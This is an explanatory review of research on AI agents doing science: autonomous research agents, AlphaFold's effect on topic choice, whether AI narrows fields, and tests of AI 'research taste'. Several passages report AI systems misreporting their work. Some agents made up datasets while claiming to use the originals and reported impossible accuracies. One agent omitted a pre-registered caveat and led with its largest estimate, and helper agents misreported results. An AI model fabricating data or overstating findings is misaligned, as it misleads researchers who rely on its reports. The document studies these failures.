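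It is harder to tell whether the questions were worth the effort, because only AI systems have reviewed the papers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave them an average of 5.4 out of 10, and Muse Wonder gave them 4.1. Both rated the papers low for novelty and placed them below the standard of a leading conference, at or near that of a workshop, where researchers present smaller or unfinished work. In 19 of 20 reviews, they also found that the study's design made the main answer partly predictable, which is a serious fault in a research question.

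Fujimura discloses some departures from the plan, such as counting a pilot run after seeing three of the later results. The AI agent that managed the runs also drafted the paper about them, and Fujimura directed the revisions. The study is good evidence that an agent can get from a broad area to a finished paper, but weak evidence that it can find a question that matters. Fujimura also considers finding such questions the system's weakest point.

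These agents chose their own questions partly for feasibility, so cases where people set the question are also worth examining.

### The hypothesis

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took a question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. The original authors wrote out the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing to produce a paper on each.

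The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They had liked the first hypotheses, which resembled their own early ideas. The problems started when the agents had to choose which ones to pursue. The agents tested the most ambitious hypotheses first, on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the results were disappointing. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. David Africa, one of the reviewers, said that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

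In the terms of the philosophers of science, the agents were decent at generating hypotheses and poor at pursuing them. They left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so a shortage of money does not explain the poor pursuit. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading an AI system's answer to a question they had answered themselves. Some members of the core team also acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that AI is about to improve itself at runaway speed. But the reviewers' complaints were specific, and the agents' own automated reviewer never accepted the papers either. Companies have released stronger models since, so the result may soon be out of date.

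Anthropic reported a more successful handover in September 2026, from a biology laboratory it had set up that spring. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that they chose one family of enzymes, reverse transcriptases, as a test case. These enzymes copy RNA into DNA, the reverse of the usual direction, and biologists already use them as laboratory tools. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 Claude agents spent around 21 hours searching a database for unusual examples. They found more than 200,000 of the enzymes, picked about 3,500 candidate systems for a closer look and cut the list to 20.

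One agent noticed a long row of repeated DNA next to a reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic claimed in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had discovered the system autonomously, with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Goel points out in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026) that biologists already knew about the enzyme. The claim to novelty rests on the repeats and a neighbouring gene for an unknown protein. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

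Within days, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputed the claim. His group said it had studied the system for four years. He said the group had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the group's work (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Anthropic denied the charge.

Yoon and colleagues have session transcripts in which the agent reads the DNA sequences directly and identifies the odd repeats. The transcripts are evidence of how the agent found the repeats in those sessions, but they can't settle a dispute about where an idea came from, because they don't show what the model had learned beforehand.

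Either way, people did more of the choosing than the word "autonomously" suggests. According to Anthropic, they picked the enzyme family and asked for unusual members of it, and Claude decided which leads to follow. If the Copenhagen group is right, scientists had singled out this same system years earlier. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* mentions a third group, a Stanford team that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

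### The experiment

People have gone furthest in handing over experiments that run entirely on a computer. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, the company's researchers chose the target proteins that the new designs should attach to, mostly from standard benchmarks so that they could compare the results with published ones. Claude then ran the design campaign with little human involvement beyond the first prompt. More than 20% of its designs worked across 15 targets, with rates for individual targets ranging from zero to 90%. These are again the company's own figures, and Anthropic expects that expert protein designers would get better results by guiding Claude along the way.

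Who does the laboratory work varies more between projects. At Chalmers, language models planned the yeast experiments and robots carried them out. In the enzyme project, Anthropic's scientists did all the laboratory work.

Carrying out experiments is also easier to hand over than choosing them. Kirgis and colleagues' agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environment, and people had to step in for only one technical fault. The reviewers had few complaints about the engineering, but they objected to the choice of data and tests, which Africa called "bizarre, and hard to understand". Automated reviewers had raised many of the same objections during the work, and the agents had responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of running the better experiment they needed.

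### Which results to report

In 2025, Sakana's developers tested a second version of The AI Scientist by submitting three of its papers for blind review at a workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and they withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Fujimura quotes them as saying they had "selected the most promising complete output" for submission. The reviewers' scores therefore reflect the developers' taste as well as the system's ability. Kirgis and colleagues warn more generally that a developer can generate papers cheaply, submit many of them and announce only the acceptances.

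Fujimura removed this filter by publishing the papers from all five runs, but the agent still decided what to put first in each paper. In the last run, it tested whether satellite data helped to match wetlands with similar water patterns. As a control, it scrambled the data, and the scrambled data changed the results about as much as the real data did. The agent had written a rule in advance to qualify its claim if this happened, but its first abstract reported the improvement without the qualification. An AI reviewer with access to the records caught this, and the agent withdrew the claim. In another run, the agent opened its abstract with the largest of four estimates.

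Other systems have done worse. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes how Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues tested the second AI Scientist and another system, Agent Laboratory. Both seem to have sometimes made up a dataset, analyzed it and reported that they had used the original. The AI Scientist also reported accuracy of 95% or even 100%, though the researchers had deliberately added errors to the data that made such scores impossible.

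Kirgis and colleagues looked for this kind of deception in their agents' records and found almost the opposite. The agents started with claims that would have been easy to promote and dropped them when the evidence didn't support them. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent noticed each time. It had explicit instructions to check their work, which may account for much of the difference.

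### What working scientists hand over

Economists who study the subject expect people to keep the harder judgements for now. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) split the production of knowledge into stages and contrast powerful design aids such as AlphaFold with "subtler" tools for generating questions. They treat human judgement as indispensable for forming explanatory hypotheses, understanding context and weighing trade-offs, particularly where data are scarce. However, they assume this in their economic model, so the model isn't evidence for it.

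In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) watched 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students, think aloud while exploring a topic with AI tools. Nine thought that people must make the core scholarly judgements, and ten used AI only for supporting tasks such as organising papers. An associate professor who studies misinformation told them that she did not rely on AI to formulate research questions or hypotheses.

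One doctoral student worried that a company might train its models on what he typed and so give away his research question, a leak the Copenhagen group would later allege. Another student listed the modest tasks she had used chatbots for, including "finding a research gap". Gautam and Choi count this as cautious, low-stakes use, but many research questions come from gaps in the literature. A scientist can hand over a good part of the agenda this way and still feel that she formulated the question herself.

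Habits also differ between people who otherwise use AI heavily. *ResearchCube* (2026), a study of a tool for comparing research ideas, briefly describes how its participants work. One engineer used AI for "everything including coding and writing" but not for generating ideas. Another participant, who worked on video models, used it for ideas as well.

*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reports using AI to "discover research topics or identify gaps", among many other tasks. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports the same use in the same words, and says AI also helped propose or refine hypotheses but didn't suggest experimental parameters or a title. The shared wording looks like an item on a standard checklist. A reader can't tell from it whether an AI system supplied the topic or only confirmed one the researchers already had in mind.

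## Has AI narrowed or widened what scientists study?

Anyone can look at the topics scientists publish on, even though scientists can't always say how much of a topic came from an AI system. The two strongest studies of those topics examine different tools and use different measures, so their findings can both be true even though they seem to contradict each other. One found that, across 41.3 million papers, research that uses AI covers a narrower range of topics than research that doesn't. The other looked at half a million proteins and found that AlphaFold drew biologists towards proteins they had neglected. Neither study establishes that AI has narrowed or widened science as a whole.

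### Forty-one million papers

Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, which *Nature* published in January 2026, examined papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where people develop AI methods, because they wanted to see what happens in fields that adopt them. (One of the four authors is James Evans, who also helped build the program that can rank ideas higher if experts are unlikely to think of them.)

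They trained a language model to recognise whether a study used AI from the paper's title and abstract. Compared with expert verdicts on a sample, the model had an F1 score of 0.875. This score combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of papers using AI that the model flagged, and its maximum is 1. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years earlier. In physics, AI users received an average of 183 citations a year, compared with 51 for everyone else, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026). These figures give young physicists a good reason to use AI, regardless of how it affects the range of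 topics in physics.

But users and non-users may have differed from the start. A rich laboratory is more likely to adopt AI early and would publish a lot anyway. Hao and colleagues therefore compared 11,019 scientists who started using AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who never used it but had received similar numbers of citations until then. By the tenth year, the users' annual citations were about 24% higher. In a similar comparison of productivity, users published about 10% more papers. So most of the raw gap disappears when the groups are matched on their early careers, and what remains could still partly reflect ambition, money or choice of subfield.

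### What shrank by 4.63%

To compare topics, Hao and colleagues used a program that turns each title and abstract into 768 numbers. One can treat these numbers as coordinates on a map, on which papers about similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field, found the centre of the sample by averaging the coordinates, and measured how far the most distant paper lay from it:

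knowledge extent = largest distance between any paper in the sample and the sample's centre

They did the same with 1,000 papers that didn't use AI, keeping the samples the same size because a larger one would reach further by chance. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

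A single outlying paper can change the extent a lot. Suppose three papers sit at positions 0, 2 and 10 on a one-dimensional map. Their centre is 4, and their extent, the distance from the centre to the farthest paper, is 6. If only the last paper moves, to 7, the centre becomes 3 and the extent 4. Extent therefore needs a second measure beside it, and Hao and colleagues also calculated entropy, which is low when papers bunch together in a few places. They found that AI papers had lower entropy too.

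The abstract describes the result as a 4.63% shrinkage in the volume of topics that scientists study, which is more than the measurement supports. The figure compares how widely AI papers and other papers spread across topics, and doesn't mean that one topic in twenty has vanished. AI papers make up less than 1% of the total. If they all clustered near the middle of a field while other research continued as before, their spread would be smaller but the field would be just as wide. The field narrows only if AI work replaces work on other topics. The career rewards make that plausible, but showing it would require following whole fields over time.

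The map also depends on the words papers use. Two papers that apply neural networks to different problems share some vocabulary, which could place them closer together on the map. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) uses a different measure of topic diversity and attributes a large part of the similarity between papers to their format. It filters out 105 stock phrases to correct for this.

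However, *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reaches a similar result without measuring distances on a map. It calculates the share of each field's papers that fall into the five biggest topics and finds that AI-based work is generally more concentrated. AI papers therefore probably do cover a narrower range, even if 4.63% is an unreliable estimate of how much narrower.

Hao and colleagues also looked at how scientists respond to each other. They measured follow-on engagement, which is how often papers that cite the same original also cite each other. Five such papers form ten pairs, so if one paper cites the other in three of those pairs, engagement is 30%. Engagement was 22% lower around AI papers than around others. The University of Chicago, where Evans works, describes the result as "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic without taking much notice of each other.

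The papers that cite a given AI paper cover a 3.46% wider range of topics than those that cite a non-AI paper, so a single AI paper doesn't seem to narrow the work that follows it. The narrowness comes from AI papers starting from similar topics.

Hao and colleagues suspect that lonely crowds also duplicate work. Among pairs of papers with a shared source, they found that the closest pairs that didn't cite each other were 76.51% closer than the closest pairs that did. However, there were about ten times as many non-citing pairs, and the closest pair in a much larger group tends to be closer anyway, so this figure deserves little weight.

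### Why AI work goes where the data are

Machine learning requires data, which some fields have much more of than others. A hospital with a hundred thousand labelled scans can train a network to read them, but someone who studies how life began has very little to train one on. Problems with plenty of data also tend to have benchmarks, which let scientists quickly show that a new method beats the old one.

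Hao and colleagues tested this explanation on 1,883 topics. The share of a topic's papers that used AI had almost no relation to how often the topic's papers were cited, how disruptive they were or how readily funders supported AI work there (all correlations were below 0.1). But AI was more common in topics whose papers often used words such as "data" and "dataset". This correlation was 0.24 for the years up to 2014, 0.36 for the deep-learning years from 2015 to 2022, and 0.43 from 2023 on.

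The word count is a crude measure of the amount of data. It is also slightly circular, because people who train a neural network usually mention their dataset. Even a correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between topics (0.43² ≈ 0.18).

The availability of data probably helps to explain which topics attract AI, but something else, perhaps imitation of successful papers, must narrow the work further. When Hao and colleagues sorted topics into ten tiers by abundance of data, AI papers still covered less ground than other papers within every tier. If data were the only cause, the difference should largely disappear between papers on equally data-rich topics.

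Hao and colleagues worry most about questions on the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are necessarily scarce. They concede that the overlapping work crowding produces can confirm results and turn them into practical solutions, but they fear that scientists will keep improving an explanation that is only the best among similar ones.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to chatbots. The most common methods in the 41.3 million papers included support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique that predates the computer. The results for the 4.8 million papers published since 2023 point the same way, though less clearly. The detector uses only titles and abstracts, so it misses cases where a scientist asks a chatbot for a research question but doesn't mention it there. Hao and colleagues therefore provide good evidence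 about AI as a tool for analysing data, but much weaker evidence about AI systems that recommend research.

### A natural experiment with proteins

AlphaFold allows a cleaner comparison, because it arrived suddenly and mattered far more for some proteins than for others. Working out a protein's structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, DeepMind put about 365,000 predicted structures online for free, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later there were more than 200 million.

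*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), a working paper not yet peer reviewed, divides 546,646 proteins into two groups. About 8% of the proteins in the database they used already had an experimental structure, so a prediction told biologists little new about them, and they served as the control group. The rest, for which AlphaFold supplied a structure where there had been none, formed the treated group. Hill and Stein counted the papers on each protein from 2017 to 2024, excluding those that reported structures, and compared how fast the number of papers grew in each group.

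Economists call this design difference-in-differences. In an invented example, annual papers on solved proteins rise from 1,000 to 1,100, a factor of 1.10, while papers on unsolved proteins rise from 100 to 132, a factor of 1.32. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 gives 1.20, so papers on unsolved proteins rose 20% relative to papers on solved ones. The division cancels anything that affected both groups in the same proportion, such as a general growth in publishing. Hill and Stein compared growth rates instead of numbers of papers because the average solved protein started with 9 to 18 times as many papers as the average unsolved one.

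The comparison supports a causal interpretation only if research on solved and unsolved proteins would have grown at the same rate without AlphaFold. Nobody can observe that, but the two did grow at similar rates before 2021 and diverged afterwards. Research on unsolved proteins then rose by an average of 16–25% relative to research on solved ones, depending on how papers about several proteins are counted, and by 35–40% by 2024. The average rise fell to 7–17% when Hill and Stein also counted a protein as solved if a moderately similar one had a known structure. A relative rise may mean that biologists moved away from well-known proteins rather than did more work overall, but in either case attention spreads to more proteins.

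Andrea Pauli, a biochemist, studies fertilisation in zebrafish. Her group knew that an egg protein called Bouncer was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. This led the group to hypothesise that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and their experiments supported the idea. AlphaFold is a tool for carrying out a research agenda, but here it also changed the agenda by making a new question easy enough to investigate.

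Something other than AlphaFold might have made neglected proteins attractive around 2021, so Hill and Stein checked which papers cited it. By 2024, papers on previously unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers on solved ones. This supports their reading, but only about 2% of all protein papers cited AlphaFold. If the 35 to 40% increase were entirely new work, more than a quarter of the 2024 papers on unsolved proteins would exist because of AlphaFold. Hill and Stein suggest that many biologists may use a predicted structure without citing it, and others may build on the work of a colleague who used one, but such uncited influence would have to be very common to explain the gap.

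DeepMind made no predictions for proteins shorter than 15 amino acids, the units that make up a protein, so Hill and Stein also compared short proteins on either side of that limit. Research grew more on those with predictions, as in the first comparison. The estimated rise for 2024 ranges from twofold to 200-fold, which is too wide a range to show how large the effect was.

Biologists kept depositing new experimental structures at about the same rate and publishing them in equally good journals, although AlphaFold was supposed to make such experiments unnecessary. They also started using AlphaFold's predictions in the experiments. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers usually reconstruct a structure from a similar known one, a technique called molecular replacement. By the end of the period, among researchers who used this technique on a protein with no similar solved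 structure and reported their starting model, more than half had started from an AlphaFold prediction. Experiments can also show what shape a protein takes when it binds to a drug, which AlphaFold's default prediction may miss. Hill and Stein add that experts may prefer to keep doing what they are good at.

Early drug development did not shift towards the newly predicted proteins either. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein and found no significant change, though the estimates are noisy and companies keep many such tests private. They suspect a structure isn't enough, because drug developers first need to know what a protein does and how it contributes to a disease. Basic research on disease did turn towards these proteins by 2024, so drug research may follow.

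### Since ChatGPT

A language model can help with almost anything a scientist does at a desk, which makes its effect on topics much harder to isolate. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues searched the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints for signs of machine-written text (*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, *Science*, December 2025). After an author's first such abstract, their output rose relative to that of similar authors, by 36.2% on a server mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science, 52.9% on one for biology and 59.8% on one for the social sciences.

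Part of the rise may be an artefact of how adoption is dated. An author counts as an adopter from the first paper that shows signs of AI, so adoption is likely to coincide with a productive spell. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and do not claim to have identified a cause.

One study examined what people read and cite, though it did not measure the range of topics. Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Readers who came to a preprint server through Bing then opened books 26.3% more often than those who came through Google, and they opened newer and less-cited work. Researchers who adopted language models became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were on average four to five months newer and no better known than before.

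This is good evidence that chatbots weren't sending everyone to the same classic papers, at least up to June 2024, when the data end. But scientists can cite more widely and still work on the same problems as everyone else.

Other studies measure topic choice more directly. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that, in a mostly biomedical sample, scientists worked across a broader set of fields after language models spread. The difference was larger for authors whose papers showed more AI writing. The paper suggests that language models may have reinforced existing habits, because scientists who already liked to explore were also quicker to adopt them.

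Trends across whole fields vary. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* reports that topic diversity in physics and mathematics barely changed after 2022. Computer science papers became more alike, which the paper attributes to the field's growing interest in deep learning and generative AI. In the health and life sciences, topic diversity was already declining and fell much faster after 2022. The timing is consistent with an effect of language models, but it is weak evidence because much else changed in medical research as the pandemic receded. Research on proteins may well have spread to neglected targets while the wider field narrowed.

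### Do people with the same model have the same ideas?

An experiment can separate help with choosing a question from help with writing up the answer, which publication records can't do. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published one in which they asked about 300 people to write very short stories and gave some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories also resembled each other more than the stories written without help. Writers couldn't have noticed this resemblance by looking only at their own stories, though they would have seen the improvement.

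Scientists might behave differently from the participants in that experiment, who lost nothing if a stranger had the same idea, because a scientist who repeats a rival's work may get no credit for it. But scientists in one field start from the same papers, so a model they share has less varied material to work from.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, combined five agent systems with five language models to generate 219,655 research ideas in various fields without human involvement. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same research area. They also stayed much closer to the agents' starting literature than later human work did, and fell in parts of the field where past papers had less impact. Fujimura's agents likewise kept returning to the same satellite dataset.

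The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because their ideas were newly generated, while a published paper follows months of work in which a surprising result may have changed its subject. Tang and Yang also found that the agents' ideas matched future human research less well. That alone is not a flaw in a source of advice, but the ideas are harder to defend when they also stay close to their sources.

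The experiment does not show what happens when a scientist reads twenty such ideas, rejects nineteen and revises the one she keeps. Her choice could restore the variety, or she could pick the same obvious idea as her colleagues.

### Where a tool helps most

Why would AlphaFold spread attention if AI papers in general are so concentrated? Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, argue in this preprint that the answer depends on where a tool improves a scientist's chances most. They place each possible project at some distance z from existing knowledge and define the tool's information gain as a ratio:

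r(z) = chance of success with the tool / chance of success without it

Sun and colleagues call a tool data-reinforcing if r falls as z grows, which means it helps most with familiar problems, and frontier-expanding if r rises with z, which means it helps most with unfamiliar ones.

Suppose a familiar project has a 60% chance of success and is worth 10 points, while an unfamiliar one has a 10% chance and is worth 40, with equal costs. Their expected values are 6 and 4, so a scientist picks the familiar project. A tool that raises the chances to 90% and 11% widens the gap, to 9 and 4.4. A tool that raises them to 66% and 30% makes the values 6.6 and 12, so the scientist switches. If the second tool had raised the unfamiliar project's chance only to 15%, its expected value would be 6 and she would stay with the familiar one, even though the tool had added more to the unfamiliar project's value.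 A frontier-expanding tool therefore has to help a good deal before scientists switch projects.

The example also shows why a tool that covers a field evenly can spread scientists' attention more widely. Hill and Stein report that AlphaFold was about equally confident in its predictions for solved and unsolved proteins. Because biologists already had structures for the solved proteins, equally good predictions brought much larger gains for the unsolved ones.

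Sun and colleagues have some evidence for this account. The share of new experimental structures that involved unfamiliar proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. It stopped falling after AlphaFold's release, though it did not clearly rise. The change was concentrated among proteins for which AlphaFold made confident predictions and largely absent where its confidence was low. This comparison is the closest thing to a test, because the field, the years and the tool are the same and mainly the quality of the prediction differs. It is imperfect because proteins with low-confidence predictions often lack a stable shape, which also makes them difficult to study.

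Using a different dataset from Hill and Stein's, they also found the shift in research that only uses structures. By 2025, the share of this research on genes without an experimental structure was 5.58 percentage points above its earlier trend.

Before AlphaFold, molecular replacement worked well only if someone had already solved a similar protein, so it favoured work on familiar proteins. Sun and colleagues class it as data-reinforcing. Hill and Stein found that just under half of crystallographers working on proteins with no known relatives used it, compared with more than 90% of those working on proteins with close ones. AlphaFold's predictions then provided starting models for unfamiliar proteins, and use among the first group rose by 21 percentage points, although the technique itself had not changed.

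This explanation of AlphaFold is persuasive, but it rests mostly on one tool, and Sun and colleagues devised it already knowing the result. It also doesn't explain why AI papers cover less ground even among topics with similar amounts of data. AlphaFold's even coverage depended on five decades of work by structural biologists, who had solved about 130,000 distinct structures, and the program could also compare related protein sequences from many organisms. Few fields have anything like that to train on, so tools of this kind may remain rare.

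Language models learn from published text, which covers popular subjects more fully than neglected ones. Their suggestions are therefore probably best on popular subjects, and the agents that Tang and Yang tested roughly fit this pattern. But as a reading aid, a language model might help most with the literature a scientist knows least, which would fit the wider reading that Kusumegi and colleagues found. The same model could therefore broaden what a scientist reads if she uses it to explore the literature, and narrow what she studies if she uses it to suggest hypotheses.

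## Can AI systems tell which questions are worth pursuing?

A narrower range of topics would be less worrying if AI systems reliably picked the best ones. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to choose problems and approaches that turn out to be worth the effort. It is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the problems that deserve work. Every test relies on a stand-in, such as what scientists went on to publish, what researchers planned to do next, or what an expert thinks of a proposal. AI systems have chosen worse than people by most of these standards, though they did better in a recent result on designing experiments.

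### Ideas before and after the work

In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, involving more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds language software, reviewers judged a language model's research ideas to be more novel than the experts' ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang then recruited 43 experts and randomly assigned each of them an idea to carry out, written by either a person or the model.

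When reviewers scored the finished projects, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the AI ideas lost their lead. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that before the projects were carried out, reviewers gave the AI ideas 6.00 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78, a difference that was not statistically significant.

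Reviewers who saw only the proposals had to guess whether the ideas would work, without the results available to reviewers of the finished projects, and they evidently overrated the AI ideas. This raises a doubt about systems like SciMuse, which was trained on first reactions to short proposals. The study does not establish that the human ideas were better, and the model that generated the AI ideas is now old. It still deserves more weight than most tests of research taste, because people carried out the ideas and were randomly assigned to them.

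Language models can be poor judges of proposals too. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether Llama 3.3, an older Meta model, could separate sound research proposals from unsound ones. With an ordinary prompt, it passed all the sound proposals but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a harsher prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. When a laboratory uses such a model as a filter, whoever writes the prompt partly decides which proposals pass.

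### Matching what scientists went on to do

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared agents' proposals with the research that people chose to do. They collected the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and let agents search it and write proposals. Six language models produced more than 90,000 proposals. The human research consisted of 11,566 papers from the same areas, published between January and August 2026.

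A language model summarised every proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model then judged whether a proposal and a paper agreed under each heading, and rare kinds of agreement counted for more. Scientists in the same field do not agree much by this measure. When Zhong and colleagues compared the 2026 papers with one another, the scores were only 11% to 14%, so they expressed the agents' scores as a share of this human level. The agents reached about 26% of that level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals helped only a little.

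Some large language models consist of many sub-networks called experts, and fetching an expert from slower memory takes time. In a 2026 paper, researchers retrained the component that picks experts to favour recently used ones. One AI proposal started from the same problem but missed this approach, instead leaving the model unchanged and trying to predict which experts it would need next. The language model that wrote it also wrote another proposal that did match the paper's approach.

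Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents find a community's directions fairly well but fall short on concrete approaches. Their evidence for the second claim is stronger than for the first. Given assigned topics in machine learning systems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched 1.8% of the human papers' problems, compared with 28.3% among the papers themselves. This was only about 6% of the human level, and its result for approaches was even lower, at 2.5%. Llama 4 Scout stayed at roughly a third of the human level in most categories.

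Zhong and colleagues found that DeepSeek's agents worked on a wide range of tasks when they were assigned topics, but a narrow range when they chose freely. The study labelled the tasks in one area, automated research, where human papers covered 200 distinct tasks. Agents that were assigned topics and could read each other's proposals covered 192, while agents that chose freely covered 36. Giving the agents that chose freely a list of the area's most common tasks raised their total only to 39.

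Zhong and colleagues tested whether proposals that match no paper are good ideas that everyone else has missed. Eleven reviewers scored 192 documents, half proposals and half 2026 papers, without knowing which were which. The proposals scored close to the papers on presentation (58 against 63 out of 100) but much lower on expected success (50 against 71). Proposals that matched no paper did worst, scoring 47 for expected success. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the unmatched ideas were mostly weak rather than overlooked.

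That reading is plausible, but the comparison favours the papers. Researchers had already tested the papers' ideas and might not have published them if the ideas had not worked. Reviewers also correctly identified 86% of the AI proposals they reviewed as machine-written, so the blinding mostly failed. Most of the six models were small or cheap.

How often a model's ideas match those a research community chose is a poor measure of their quality. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model but got the lowest overall rating from reviewers, 22.5 compared with 49.5 for the papers. Zhong and colleagues accept that their matching score describes what a community chose and does not define scientific merit.

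### Choosing between two directions

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave models a smaller decision, a choice between two plans for future research. They made 80 pairs by matching the plans in 19 machine learning papers with plausible plans from similar papers. For example, one paper trained agents to search the biomedical literature, and it planned to give them tools that scientists use, such as a way to follow citations. The alternative plan was to let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

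Eight models saw each pair in both orders. Depending on the model, they chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of the pairs, compared with 25% for random picking. They chose the alternative both times in 15.0% to 36.2%. In the remaining pairs, the choice changed with the order, so it showed little preference for either direction.

The authors' choice is not a correct answer, and other people often disagree with it. In a pilot, ten participants chose the authors' direction 61% of the time on a subset of the pairs. Each participant saw a pair in only one order. If a model's choice that flipped with the order counts as half a match, all eight models match the authors' choice between 54% and 76% of the time. This evidence does not clearly show that the models choose differently from people.

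The models may, however, share some preferences. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four models stably preferred the alternative. When they departed from the authors' plans to improve a method or build an application, they often chose to scale the work up or make it more general. Trehan and Chopra did not adjust for how often each kind of swap was available, so this only describes what the models chose. But if many laboratories ask the same few models what to do next, a shared preference could shift a field even though each choice is defensible.

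### Working on a question that people chose

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tests what happens after people have supplied the question. It describes Station, an environment in which six agents based on three companies' models choose their own lines of research, run experiments and read each other's papers. Du and Chung gave the agents the main questions of three papers from a leading AI conference, without the findings or access to the web. They had divided each paper's findings into ten to twelve parts, and they counted how many of these the agents rediscovered.

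Station's agents recovered 62.7% on average. With similar experiment time, Sakana's second AI Scientist recovered 14.4% to 20.6%, depending on the model, and a multi-agent version of OpenAI's Codex recovered 15.4%. Some of the models may have been trained on the oldest of the three papers, since it appeared in 2025. But memorization cannot explain the gap, because the other systems ran on the same models and recovered less than a fifth of that paper.

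Du and Chung designed two of Station's features to stop agents from giving up too early. A supervising agent keeps the others on an approved direction for at least 60 of the 300 rounds, and every 50 rounds each agent must review its work as an outside expert would. Without these features, recovery on one paper fell from 75.8% to 57.9%.

The agents were less impressive when they went beyond the original findings. An author of one of the three papers rated 24 of their proposals that did not overlap with it, and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5. The usual complaint was that they dwelt on details that would say little about the main question. This is one person's opinion, and authors may prefer ideas that resemble their own. (Chung is also a co-author of that paper.)

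Du and Chung attribute part of this to the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest. One question was how neural networks represent time and forget what they no longer need. Many agents tried to improve the networks' memory, which gave them a score to raise, and neglected to explain the forgetting. Recovery on this paper was the lowest of the three, at 41.9%.

The best model now beats experts when the problem is fixed and the score is clear. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark from P-Zero Research, measures how much computing a researcher's experiments need to reach a given result on eight AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. AI systems can therefore now design good experiments. Kirgis and colleagues' agents chose experiments badly a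 few months earlier, but they ran on an older model and worked on open questions, and either difference could explain the result.

Pursuing an idea well also means revising it when the evidence contradicts it. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, with tasks such as working out which ions a solution contains. In 68% of the records they analysed, an agent gathered evidence and then ignored it, and in only 26% an agent revised a belief because a result contradicted it.

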